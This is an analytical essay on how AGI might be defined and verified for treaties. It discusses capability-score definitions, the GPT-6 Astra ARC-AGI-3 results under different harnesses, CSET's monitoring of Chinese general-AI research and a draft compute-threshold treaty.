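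One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They build ten domains from the rest, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
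| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil, or answer without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
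| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities with fixed shares. In reasoning, for example, working out a hidden rule from examples is worth 4% and planning 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but do not tie the score to a fixed set of questions. People grade a system by hand with the best tests they can find, so two graders may reach different totals. Leaving the choice of tests open makes the definition harder to cheat and slower to go out of date, but a court or an inspectorate would want a more repeatable method.

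Newer official scores are hard to find. In August 2026, the definition's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November.

Published criticism is mostly about the choices the theory does not settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits several definitions of AGI, credits this one with taking its list of abilities from a source that its proponents cannot rewrite. But the proponents still choose how to weight and combine the scores, how to adapt human tests to machines, and what memory a system may use during a test.

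These choices can change a score considerably. A system that answered everything correctly but slowly could lose up to 10% for speed. A system trained only in Chinese would lose 3% for English usage, and more wherever the tests are in English, although its abilities might worry a foreign government just as much.

Burnell and colleagues also criticize existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with people. The label "well-educated adult" is a little misleading because, as Hendrycks and colleagues explain, a score of 100% requires mastery of every area they test. Most graduates would presumably score lower and so would not count as general intelligences by this standard.

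### Full marks in nine domains and zero in memory

Suppose a system gets full marks in nine domains and nothing for long-term memory storage:

(9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%

Hendrycks and colleagues use this example themselves and warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia that the total score does not show. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The system is not AGI under their own definition, which requires a score of 100%. At that threshold, using an average or a minimum gives the same result, since ten scores can average 100% only if every score is 100%. A law would probably need a lower pass mark, because test results always contain some error, and the choice would then matter. With a pass mark of 90%, the forgetful system is AGI if the mark applies to the average, but falls far short if it applies to every domain.

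Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it lets strengths make up for a missing ability. His alternative uses a family of averages:

score = (average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

*s* is a system's score in each domain, and *p* controls how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%.

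| Rule | Score of the forgetful system | AGI with a pass mark of 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | Yes |
| Most domains must pass | 9 of 10 pass | Yes, unless memory is compulsory |
| Fourati's measure | About 38% | No |
| Every domain must pass | Lowest score is 0% | No |

Fourati's measure exposes the missing memory, but its exact value is partly arbitrary. A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, yet GPT-5 gets 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of full marks. If he had chosen a trillionth, GPT-5 would have got about 4%. A rule that requires a minimum in every area is easier to explain and check. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a rule for its own list of abilities.

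The minimum seems right for deciding whether a system resembles a human mind. It is a poor guide to danger, because a system that keeps no memories from one day to the next might still plan a cyberattack in an afternoon. Hendrycks and colleagues define "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI" separately, and say that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before AGI. A limit based on the minimum would also be easy to evade, because a developer could leave out one ability and add it after the inspection. A treaty would do better to limit the dangerous abilities themselves.

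### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's creation. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

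Neither of them named a definition or a test. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks the term has become marketing, and Sam Altman had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

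The replies also relied on different standards. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would disqualify Astra if AGI had to match people at everything, but it would hardly affect an average score. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is an equally good reason to reject Brockman's claim and any confident denial that Astra is AGI.

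Other sceptics questioned how well Astra would perform outside tests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considered the model a genuine advance but expected it to have many problems with open-ended work. He also noted that enthusiasts had got early access while sceptics had not. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though it did them faster. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. His criterion concerns how a system learns, so a system could not meet it through skill alone.

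A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins its list with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It also includes the Lovelace test, which asks for a creation that the machine's designers cannot explain, and Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Other tests on the list cover paid employment, Atari games, robotics and driving.

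For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities. The society correctly concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, but a list that combines abilities as different as conversation and driving was unlikely to produce a verdict in any case.

The list also includes ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Marcus had earlier suggested five tasks, which Morris and colleagues describe: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning written mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The list of ten omits cooking and adds harder tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery.

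Marcus and Brundage would accept success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. A system could therefore fail two tasks completely, which a minimum score on every task would not allow. But very few well-educated adults could do eight of the tasks, so a system could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and still fail Marcus and Brundage's test.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

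Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, was the strongest numerical evidence behind the talk of an AGI era. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that François Chollet, who created the series, has argued that ordinary benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can train a model to be skilled with enough data. The games are therefore meant to be new to the player.

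*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the games work. At each step, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of allowed actions. The player is not told the rules or the goal, so has to experiment. The score depends on how many actions the player takes to finish each level compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

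According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public helped set this baseline, which is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. It therefore describes successful players rather than typical ones.

A language model cannot play a game without a harness, the software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it retains from one move to the next. ARC Prize tested Astra with two:

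- The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write down.
- The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features. It kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories instead of cutting them off.

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, so the full results give a fairer comparison.

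| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects the model's score with the adapter, but without the adapter the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% and is, oddly, higher with no reasoning than with a little.

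OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

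Using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Zeng and colleagues achieved a much higher score of 95.35% on the public games. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. The score is somewhat inflated because they used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games with scores below 80 and kept the better result. Even so, the model scored 13%, 38% and 95% in a single month with the same parameters.

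*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) takes the gap as a reason to discount OpenAI's claim, but its title goes too far. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and similar settings had taken GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, so most of the improvement beyond that must come from Astra itself. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, which arguably makes the adapter the fairer comparison with human players. But OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced the 99.9% as its headline result, and a reader who saw only that number would not know how much it depended on the set-up.

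The disagreement is partly about whether AGI is a property of a model or of a system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not reveal the parts and may not be able to separate them. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone writes better software around it. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard a very long conversation history as a workaround that hides a lack of long-term memory, so Astra's adapter would probably earn it no points in that domain.

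Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would cover only a small part of the definition in "A Definition of AGI". The paper places the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7% out of a possible 10%, so full marks would have raised its total from 57% to 60%. ARC Prize likewise said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

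A definition of AGI based on a test score therefore has to specify the model version, harness, reasoning effort, tools, number of attempts, set of questions and human comparison group, along with the required score. Without these details, a rule that applied to any model scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would cover Astra under some test conditions and exempt it under others.

The rule would also become outdated quickly. The best verified score by a frontier model was 0.51% in March 2026, and Astra reached 99.9% in September. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Within eight months, the test could no longer distinguish the leading models from one another, and most treaties take longer than that to negotiate.

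### What a verifier would need

OpenAI wanted a high score, but a government would want a low one under an agreement that restricted highly capable systems. The government could get a low score without tampering with the model. Astra scores 17.5% with the standard harness and low reasoning effort, and a government could defend both as normal settings. A verifier would therefore have to look for the best performance that anyone can get from a model. It would be hard to know when to stop looking, because outsiders may find a better harness months later, as Zeng and colleagues did.

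Verifiers would also need access to the model. ARC Prize tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation and could not see the private reasoning that the adapter preserved. That arrangement is acceptable when a company wants a good result, but an inspector who only queries a model on the company's server cannot be sure which model answered or whether the company weakened it for the test. Running the model on a computer that the inspector controls would be safer, though the company would have to hand over the parameters, which it will regard as among its most valuable secrets.

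The parties would also have to agree on the tests. American researchers already disagree among themselves, and in China Zhu Songchun has proposed his own test of general AI. Any agreed test would need protection from developers who train on the questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one method, reporting top scores only on unpublished puzzles. Burnell and colleagues also want independent auditors, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to see whether the score drops.

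GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. This gap is a reason to prefer the unpublished set, although it does not prove that OpenAI trained on the public games, since the two sets may differ in difficulty. Inspectors would find it hard to keep a test secret, however, because the laboratory has the questions once they reach its server. The inspectors then need new questions for the next visit, and new games also require new human players to set the baseline.

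Unreleased models are another difficulty. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had only formalised and checked it. The AGI Society rightly refused to credit Astra with the proof, but a verifier would have been more interested in the stronger model, which the public could not use.

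An agreement could require a test before a company uses a model internally and another after substantial post-training. Because developers save many intermediate versions of a model, the agreement would have to state which ones must be tested.

A capable system may also be hard to find. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model for nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The competition uses its own conditions, so the score does not show that the model is better than Astra with the standard harness. But the hardware would fit under a desk, so an inspector counting large data centres would miss it.

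Capability-based definitions handle unfamiliar technology well, because a tester can give the same puzzle to a language model or a brain-like machine. However, they cannot help anyone discover such systems, because a system can be tested only after it exists and someone gives testers access to it. If a government does not disclose a laboratory, inspectors have to learn of it from other evidence, such as its purchases, staff or publications.

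## China's research on general AI and the attempt to monitor it

Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, have studied general AI in China for years using publications, grants and staff lists. Their lead analyst, William Hannas, was formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources (publicly available information). CSET has looked for research based on brains, robots and built-in values as well as language models, so its work is a detailed example of how to monitor alternative AI programmes. The analysts first had to decide what to look for, and their answer has changed over time.

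### One Chinese term and three translations

The Chinese term is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), literally "general artificial intelligence". Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that translators render it as AGI, general AI or general-purpose AI, depending on context. Hannas and Chang told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the concept that Ben Goertzel was calling AGI. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but thought people might misunderstand the abbreviation "GAI".

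In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promised to "explore pathways toward the development of" *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The translation chosen for this term can change what China's goal seems to be.

| Translation | What the government would be exploring | What a foreign analyst might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Models that do many tasks, as chatbots already do | This is ordinary industrial policy |
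| General AI | Systems that cope with new situations by themselves, whether or not they resemble people | China is funding research with an open-ended goal |
| AGI | Machines that match people across most cognitive tasks | China is competing with the American laboratories |

Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation of the term in 2017 but no longer is. The 2026 plan mentions "general-purpose large models" separately, so the term presumably means something else. This is a good argument against the weakest translation, but it does not settle the choice between the other two. Qian also notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

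CSET used to avoid "AGI". In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) objected that people associate the term with human traits such as emotion, consciousness and morality, which a very capable machine may not need. Developers might then aim for more than they need, and analysts might ignore programmes that do not imitate people. Hannas and colleagues instead used "general AI" for broadly capable software that works autonomously in new circumstances, whether above or below human level. Similarly, CSET's translator of Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean broad capability by the original term, rather than something like human cognition.

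Hannas and Chang have since changed their position. They told Kuo that, in the thousands of documents their team has studied, writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. CSET's January 2025 report still avoided "AGI", but it defined general AI as matching or exceeding most human cognitive skills, which is the usual definition of AGI. Its May and December 2025 reports use the term. Someone who read only CSET's reports might therefore think China had raised its ambitions between 2022 and 2025, although part of the change was in CSET's vocabulary.

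The 2022 definition still seems better for monitoring, because a system can be dangerous without matching people at most things. But almost any ambitious AI laboratory fits it.

### Spiking networks

In 2022 CSET monitored mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged that mainstream machine learning, with its large models and datasets, gets most of the resources in China, as it does elsewhere.

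Some of the brain-inspired work uses spiking neural networks. In an ordinary neural network, each artificial neuron passes on a number whenever the network runs. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a pulse only when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron keeps half its charge from one step to the next, receives 0.6 at every step and fires at 1:

- step 1: 0.6
- step 2: 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9
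- step 3: 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, so the neuron fires and resets to zero

A stronger input would make a neuron fire sooner, so the timing of the pulses carries information. The network can also learn from timing by strengthening a connection when one neuron regularly fires just before another. On suitable hardware, a neuron that is not firing uses very little power.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation is building a general AI platform from such networks. He believes that only a system that mirrors the brain's structure and the mechanisms of evolution can truly benefit people. In 2020, Zhejiang University and a provincial laboratory completed a brain-like computer called the Darwin Mouse. It has about 120 million spiking neurons, roughly as many as a mouse has, though this does not give it a mouse's abilities. It uses 350–500 watts, less than a single H100 can draw,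 so an inspector looking for unusual electricity use would not find it.

### Zhu Songchun's value-driven machines

Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher, moved from the University of California, Los Angeles to China in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He compares the progress of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. These models use "big data" for a "small task", since they learn from trillions of words to predict the next word. Zhu wants a machine that learns from little data and can do many things.

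According to Hannas and colleagues, Zhu has three criteria for general AI:

- It can manage unlimited tasks, including ones that nobody defined in advance.
- It is autonomous, which includes setting its own tasks.
- Values drive it, rather than data.

A household robot that is washing up might see a toddler climbing towards an open window. If it values the child's safety above clean plates, it will give itself the task of closing the window without being told. To do this it needs a model of the situation, a way to compare outcomes and a set of values to rank them by. Zhu's institute calls its design CUV, for cognition, utility and value, according to Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026). The institute's test of general AI grades a machine's values, from those concerning itself to those concerning a group, as well as its vision, language, cognition, movement and learning.

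No tester can check an unlimited number of tasks, so an inspector would have to test a sample. The requirement about values is a bigger problem for a treaty because it concerns how a machine works. A language model could perform every task Zhu requires and still fail this requirement, so his criteria might exempt the most capable existing systems.

Hannas and colleagues also think Zhu's approach is politically attractive, because a machine with the Communist Party's values built in would be easier to control than a chatbot. This is plausible but partly their inference. In the passages they quote, Zhu says AI needs to understand human values before people can trust it in important parts of the economy.

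### Embodied AI in Beijing and Wuhan

An embodied system learns from the results of its own actions. For example, a robot looks at a cup, predicts what will happen if it grips the handle, tries it, and adjusts its model if the cup slips. A language model can only learn about slipping cups from descriptions and pictures. Many Chinese scientists think learning through action is essential for general intelligence, and they count having a virtual body in a simulated world as embodiment too.

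Chinese officials began promoting embodied AI in about 2023. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen policies and conferences since then. A grading standard from October 2024 has AGI as its final stage. In February 2025, Beijing's city government set a target of about 10,000 embodied robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Tsinghua University in Beijing published 43 papers on embodied AI between January 2022 and September 2025, the most of any Chinese institution. Nine of the top twelve institutions were in Beijing or Shanghai.

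Embodied AI often supplements large models rather than replacing them. Beijing's plan calls for a large model to serve as the robot's "brain". MERICS's *Embodied AI* reports that China's humanoid-robot industry also depends on Nvidia's chips and software. Monitoring chips would therefore probably reveal something about this work.

In Wuhan, an institute led by Peking University, with Zhu as its chief scientist, has been developing a "large-scale social simulator" since 2022. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a virtual society of millions of simulated people, based on data about individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test policies, and Zhu says it could monitor population flows and give early warnings. The developers also expect their AI to become more intelligent by interacting with this society.

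The simulator might help to produce AGI, or it might remain a tool for planning and surveillance. Most of the evidence that it leads to AGI comes from its developers, who have an interest in making it sound important. A monitor could not tell from outside whether it was a step towards AGI or only a planning and surveillance tool, because both would use the same sensors, staff and computers.

The amount of computing power would not settle the question either. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts a large model from the Institute of Automation, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, or 4 × 10^17 operations a second. That is about 400 H100-equivalents, if the centre counts operations in the same number format. At 40% of that speed, it would take about 20 years to reach California's threshold:

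10^26 / (0.4 × 4 × 10^17) ≈ 6 × 10^8 seconds

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp or implanted electrodes. Software learns which patterns go with which intention, such as moving a cursor left, and some devices also stimulate the brain. Several Chinese groups use the technology in medicine. Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, for example, is studying it as a treatment for depression. Others want to enhance healthy people, and Yu Shan of the Institute of Automation expects such interfaces to eventually expand the brain's functions.

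CSET counts brain-computer interfaces as a route to general AI because a person and a machine together might achieve more than either alone. This is the least convincing of the routes, since a developer cannot copy a person with an implant the way it can copy a model. It is also hard to define, because tests that compare machines with people do not work when a person is part of the machine, and a hospital could use the same equipment to study both treatment and enhancement.

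### A database and a prototype watchboard

Hannas and colleagues described about 30 Chinese organisations in 2022 and used them to start a database. They added speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found through searches of Chinese journals. The database linked people and organisations so that analysts could see, for instance, who wrote papers with whom.

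They also built a prototype "watchboard", a tool that alerts analysts to possible progress. They listed general warning signs, research topics to watch, and keywords in English and Chinese. The warning signs included bigger budgets, new buildings, more research on monkeys and the "disappearance" of important researchers. Software searched the database, collections of scholarly papers, news feeds and the internet for the keywords, and people examined the results.

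The system recorded who was taking steps towards general AI, "as shown by overt expressions and other common measures", rather than how capable anyone's AI was. This works well for scientists who want attention, but an undeclared programme would presumably avoid such expressions. Analysts would then depend on signs such as missing researchers, which also have innocent explanations.

The 2022 paper reports one success and one failure. The success was at Xiamen University, where an AGI project had ended in 2011. Searches ten years later found a new AI institute, researchers who wrote about AGI, and 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent. The analysts found no clear AGI programme, but said this was probably "a distinction without a difference". That seems too generous, because many large universities would have joint papers and interested professors. Still, the searches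 usefully identified a place worth watching.

CSET's monitoring failed in the case of Wuhan. One of the city's university schools had produced the second-highest number of AI papers in China in 2020. A brain-imaging project in the city had also received a grant of $10.2 million, nearly 90 times the average for the AI and brain projects CSET was counting, but the analysts excluded it from their totals as an outlier. They also missed the opening of the city's AI computing centre in May 2021.

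Excluding outliers is normal when estimating an average, but a monitor needs to find them. A watchboard should probably flag any grant that is, say, ten times the usual size, even if most turn out to be for expensive equipment such as microscopes.

### Keywords as a definition

A keyword list determines what a monitoring system can find, so in practice it is a definition of AI. The 2022 list, which CSET published four months before ChatGPT came out, has entries for "mind uploading" and "brain in a vat" but none for large language models. Some of its Chinese terms would also have caused problems.

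| English entry | Chinese term on the list | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | 体现 | This is a common word for "reflect" or "show". AI researchers write 具身. |
| Architecture search | 建筑搜索 | The first word refers to buildings, not to the design of neural networks. |
| Intelligence explosion | 知识爆炸 | This means "knowledge explosion". |
| Recursive self-improvement | 递归自我完善 | Qian gives 递归自我改进, so an exact search for one would miss the other. |
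| Relative strength index (RSI) | 相对强度指数 | This is a measure of share prices. In AI, RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. |

The authors called the list a first attempt and planned to revise it with experts and software. The mistakes are small and easy to correct, but someone who relied on this entry for embodiment would have got articles on every subject and missed many of the papers that CSET later counted.

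Correct translations would not help when researchers use different words. Qian describes a Shanghai laboratory whose system fed records of its own work back into training and discovered over 100 neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. In Qian's view, both were attempting recursive self-improvement, but neither used the term in English or Chinese. Qian does not think they were hiding anything, since they had practical reasons to automate their work and no reason to use Silicon Valley's vocabulary.

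For the January 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues used a narrower search, looking for papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that combined a term for AGI or general AI with a term for language models. They found 78 papers, 35 in CSET's collection and 43 through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, and an expert read the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 that address the weaknesses of language models.

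These 24 papers show that well-known Chinese scientists were working on the weaknesses they complained about in public. They do not show how common such work was, because the researchers did not count papers by people who were content with language models or run the same search for American authors. Several of the papers, such as a survey of in-context learning and a study of more efficient fine-tuning, are about using language models better rather than replacing them. The search could also miss papers on spiking networks that never mentioned language models, although these would be more relevant to an alternative programme.

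A monitor could reduce these problems by running several searches with different assumptions. One might track vocabulary, another the movements of known researchers, and another any unusual spending, whatever the project is called. Each would miss some projects, but a project would go unnoticed only if every search missed it.

### What language models have done since

In their January 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues argued that language models lacked a "reasoning engine" and that there was no theoretical basis for expecting better word prediction to produce reasoning. They thought OpenAI's o1, which worked through a problem before answering, was an improvement but did not solve the underlying problem. Several of the Chinese scientists they quoted agreed, and Zhu said language models lacked causal and mathematical reasoning.

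GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof show that this argument is now out of date. Even if these models have no separate part for reasoning, as a critic could still say, we can no longer infer from that what they are unable to do.

Some of the other criticisms have held up better. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025. One of the 24 highlighted papers describes a brain-inspired method that reduces forgetting with little computation, and methods like this may become part of language models instead of replacing them.

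Other routes to general AI are worth watching even if language models are not a dead end, because a method that worked with little computation would escape both domestic compute thresholds and a treaty based on chips. Governments also do not always choose the most efficient route. Iraq's uranium enrichment programme, for example, used a technique that other countries had abandoned. AI systems that design other AI systems may also produce new methods faster than analysts can update their keywords.

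Monitoring this research would also cost little. In 2022 CSET proposed a team of about eleven people, mostly linguists and analysts, and estimated that China employed 100,000 people to follow foreign technology. Such a team should probably still spend most of its time on large models, since most of China's effort goes there.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The government was instead trying to spread AI through the economy, and there was no sign of a huge state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. According to The Wire China, American companies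 use the supposed race to argue against regulation.

Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan have made a similar argument. In its response, CSET agrees that China is ahead in applying AI across society but denies that China has given up on AGI. In the December 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues add that Chinese scientists and officials see no conflict between applying AI and pursuing AGI. For example, a factory robot does useful work and also collects the experience that, on this view, AGI requires.

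Much of this disagreement is about the word "racing". A country can fund several routes to AGI without treating it as urgent, and most of the evidence fits that description. CSET's quotations from scientists show that many of them want to build AGI, but scientists who need funding have good reason to describe their work in grand terms. Beijing's targets for robots and revenue fit Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account, while a national standard that ends in AGI fits CSET's.

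Qian takes a sensible position between these two views, describing China's government as curious about AGI but not yet convinced. Scientists and companies are pushing for AGI by presenting their research as a contribution to the state's economic plans, and they are gaining influence. In April 2025, Professor Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. He thinks of AGI as machines that act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Chip shortages give Chinese researchers another reason to prefer theories in which robots and factories matter more than computing power.

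Official Chinese statements on AI differed in 2026. The annual Government Work Report called for large-scale commercial use of AI, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that in September, after a week of American warnings that AI might destroy humanity, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers mostly regarded AI as powerful but governable.

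Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some readers may take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the article did not call for slowing down. The translation is again uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the phrase, 智能爆发, as a looser "intelligence burst". CSET's 2022 keyword for an intelligence explosion would not have matched this phrase.

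Company leaders have become more direct. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, The Wire China's account describes 2025 better than late 2026, at least for the companies. The government's allocation of money and chips would be more reliable evidence than its wording of whether it has also changed its mind.

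## A draft treaty that defines dangerous AI by chips and computation

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a draft treaty that sets limits on AI mainly in numbers of chips and arithmetic operations, because outsiders can check where a government sends its chips more easily than what it hopes to build with them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries that AI could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which might take decades.

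The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would organise inspections and update the definitions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. But they wrote out the definitions in full and explained their choices, so readers can work out what an inspector would have to do to apply each one.

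A mistake in these definitions could do great harm because the draft lets a state respond to credible evidence of a dangerous violation with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. An overly broad definition could therefore contribute to a war, rather than just wasting a company's money as it usually would in a domestic law.

### Countable limits in place of superintelligence

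The draft's definition of AI is about as broad as the OECD's. It covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions". Scher and colleagues adapted it from an American whistleblower bill and admit that it may be too broad, since it seems to include spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent another technique and use it to advance AI quickly.

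The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for this safely, so the parties presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and breaks the limits on training was aiming for superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only that the training broke a limit, using evidence about chips, time and code.

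| Term | What it covers | What an inspector could observe | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | Training above 10^24 operations, which the draft bans | Chips, running time and the developer's records | Nothing, though the number can change |
| Post-training threshold | Further training of a model above 10^23 operations, also banned | The same, plus evidence that the model already existed | Whether successive runs add up |
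| Monitored threshold | Training above 10^22 operations, which needs approval | The declared plan, code and data | How to monitor the run, which an annex would settle |
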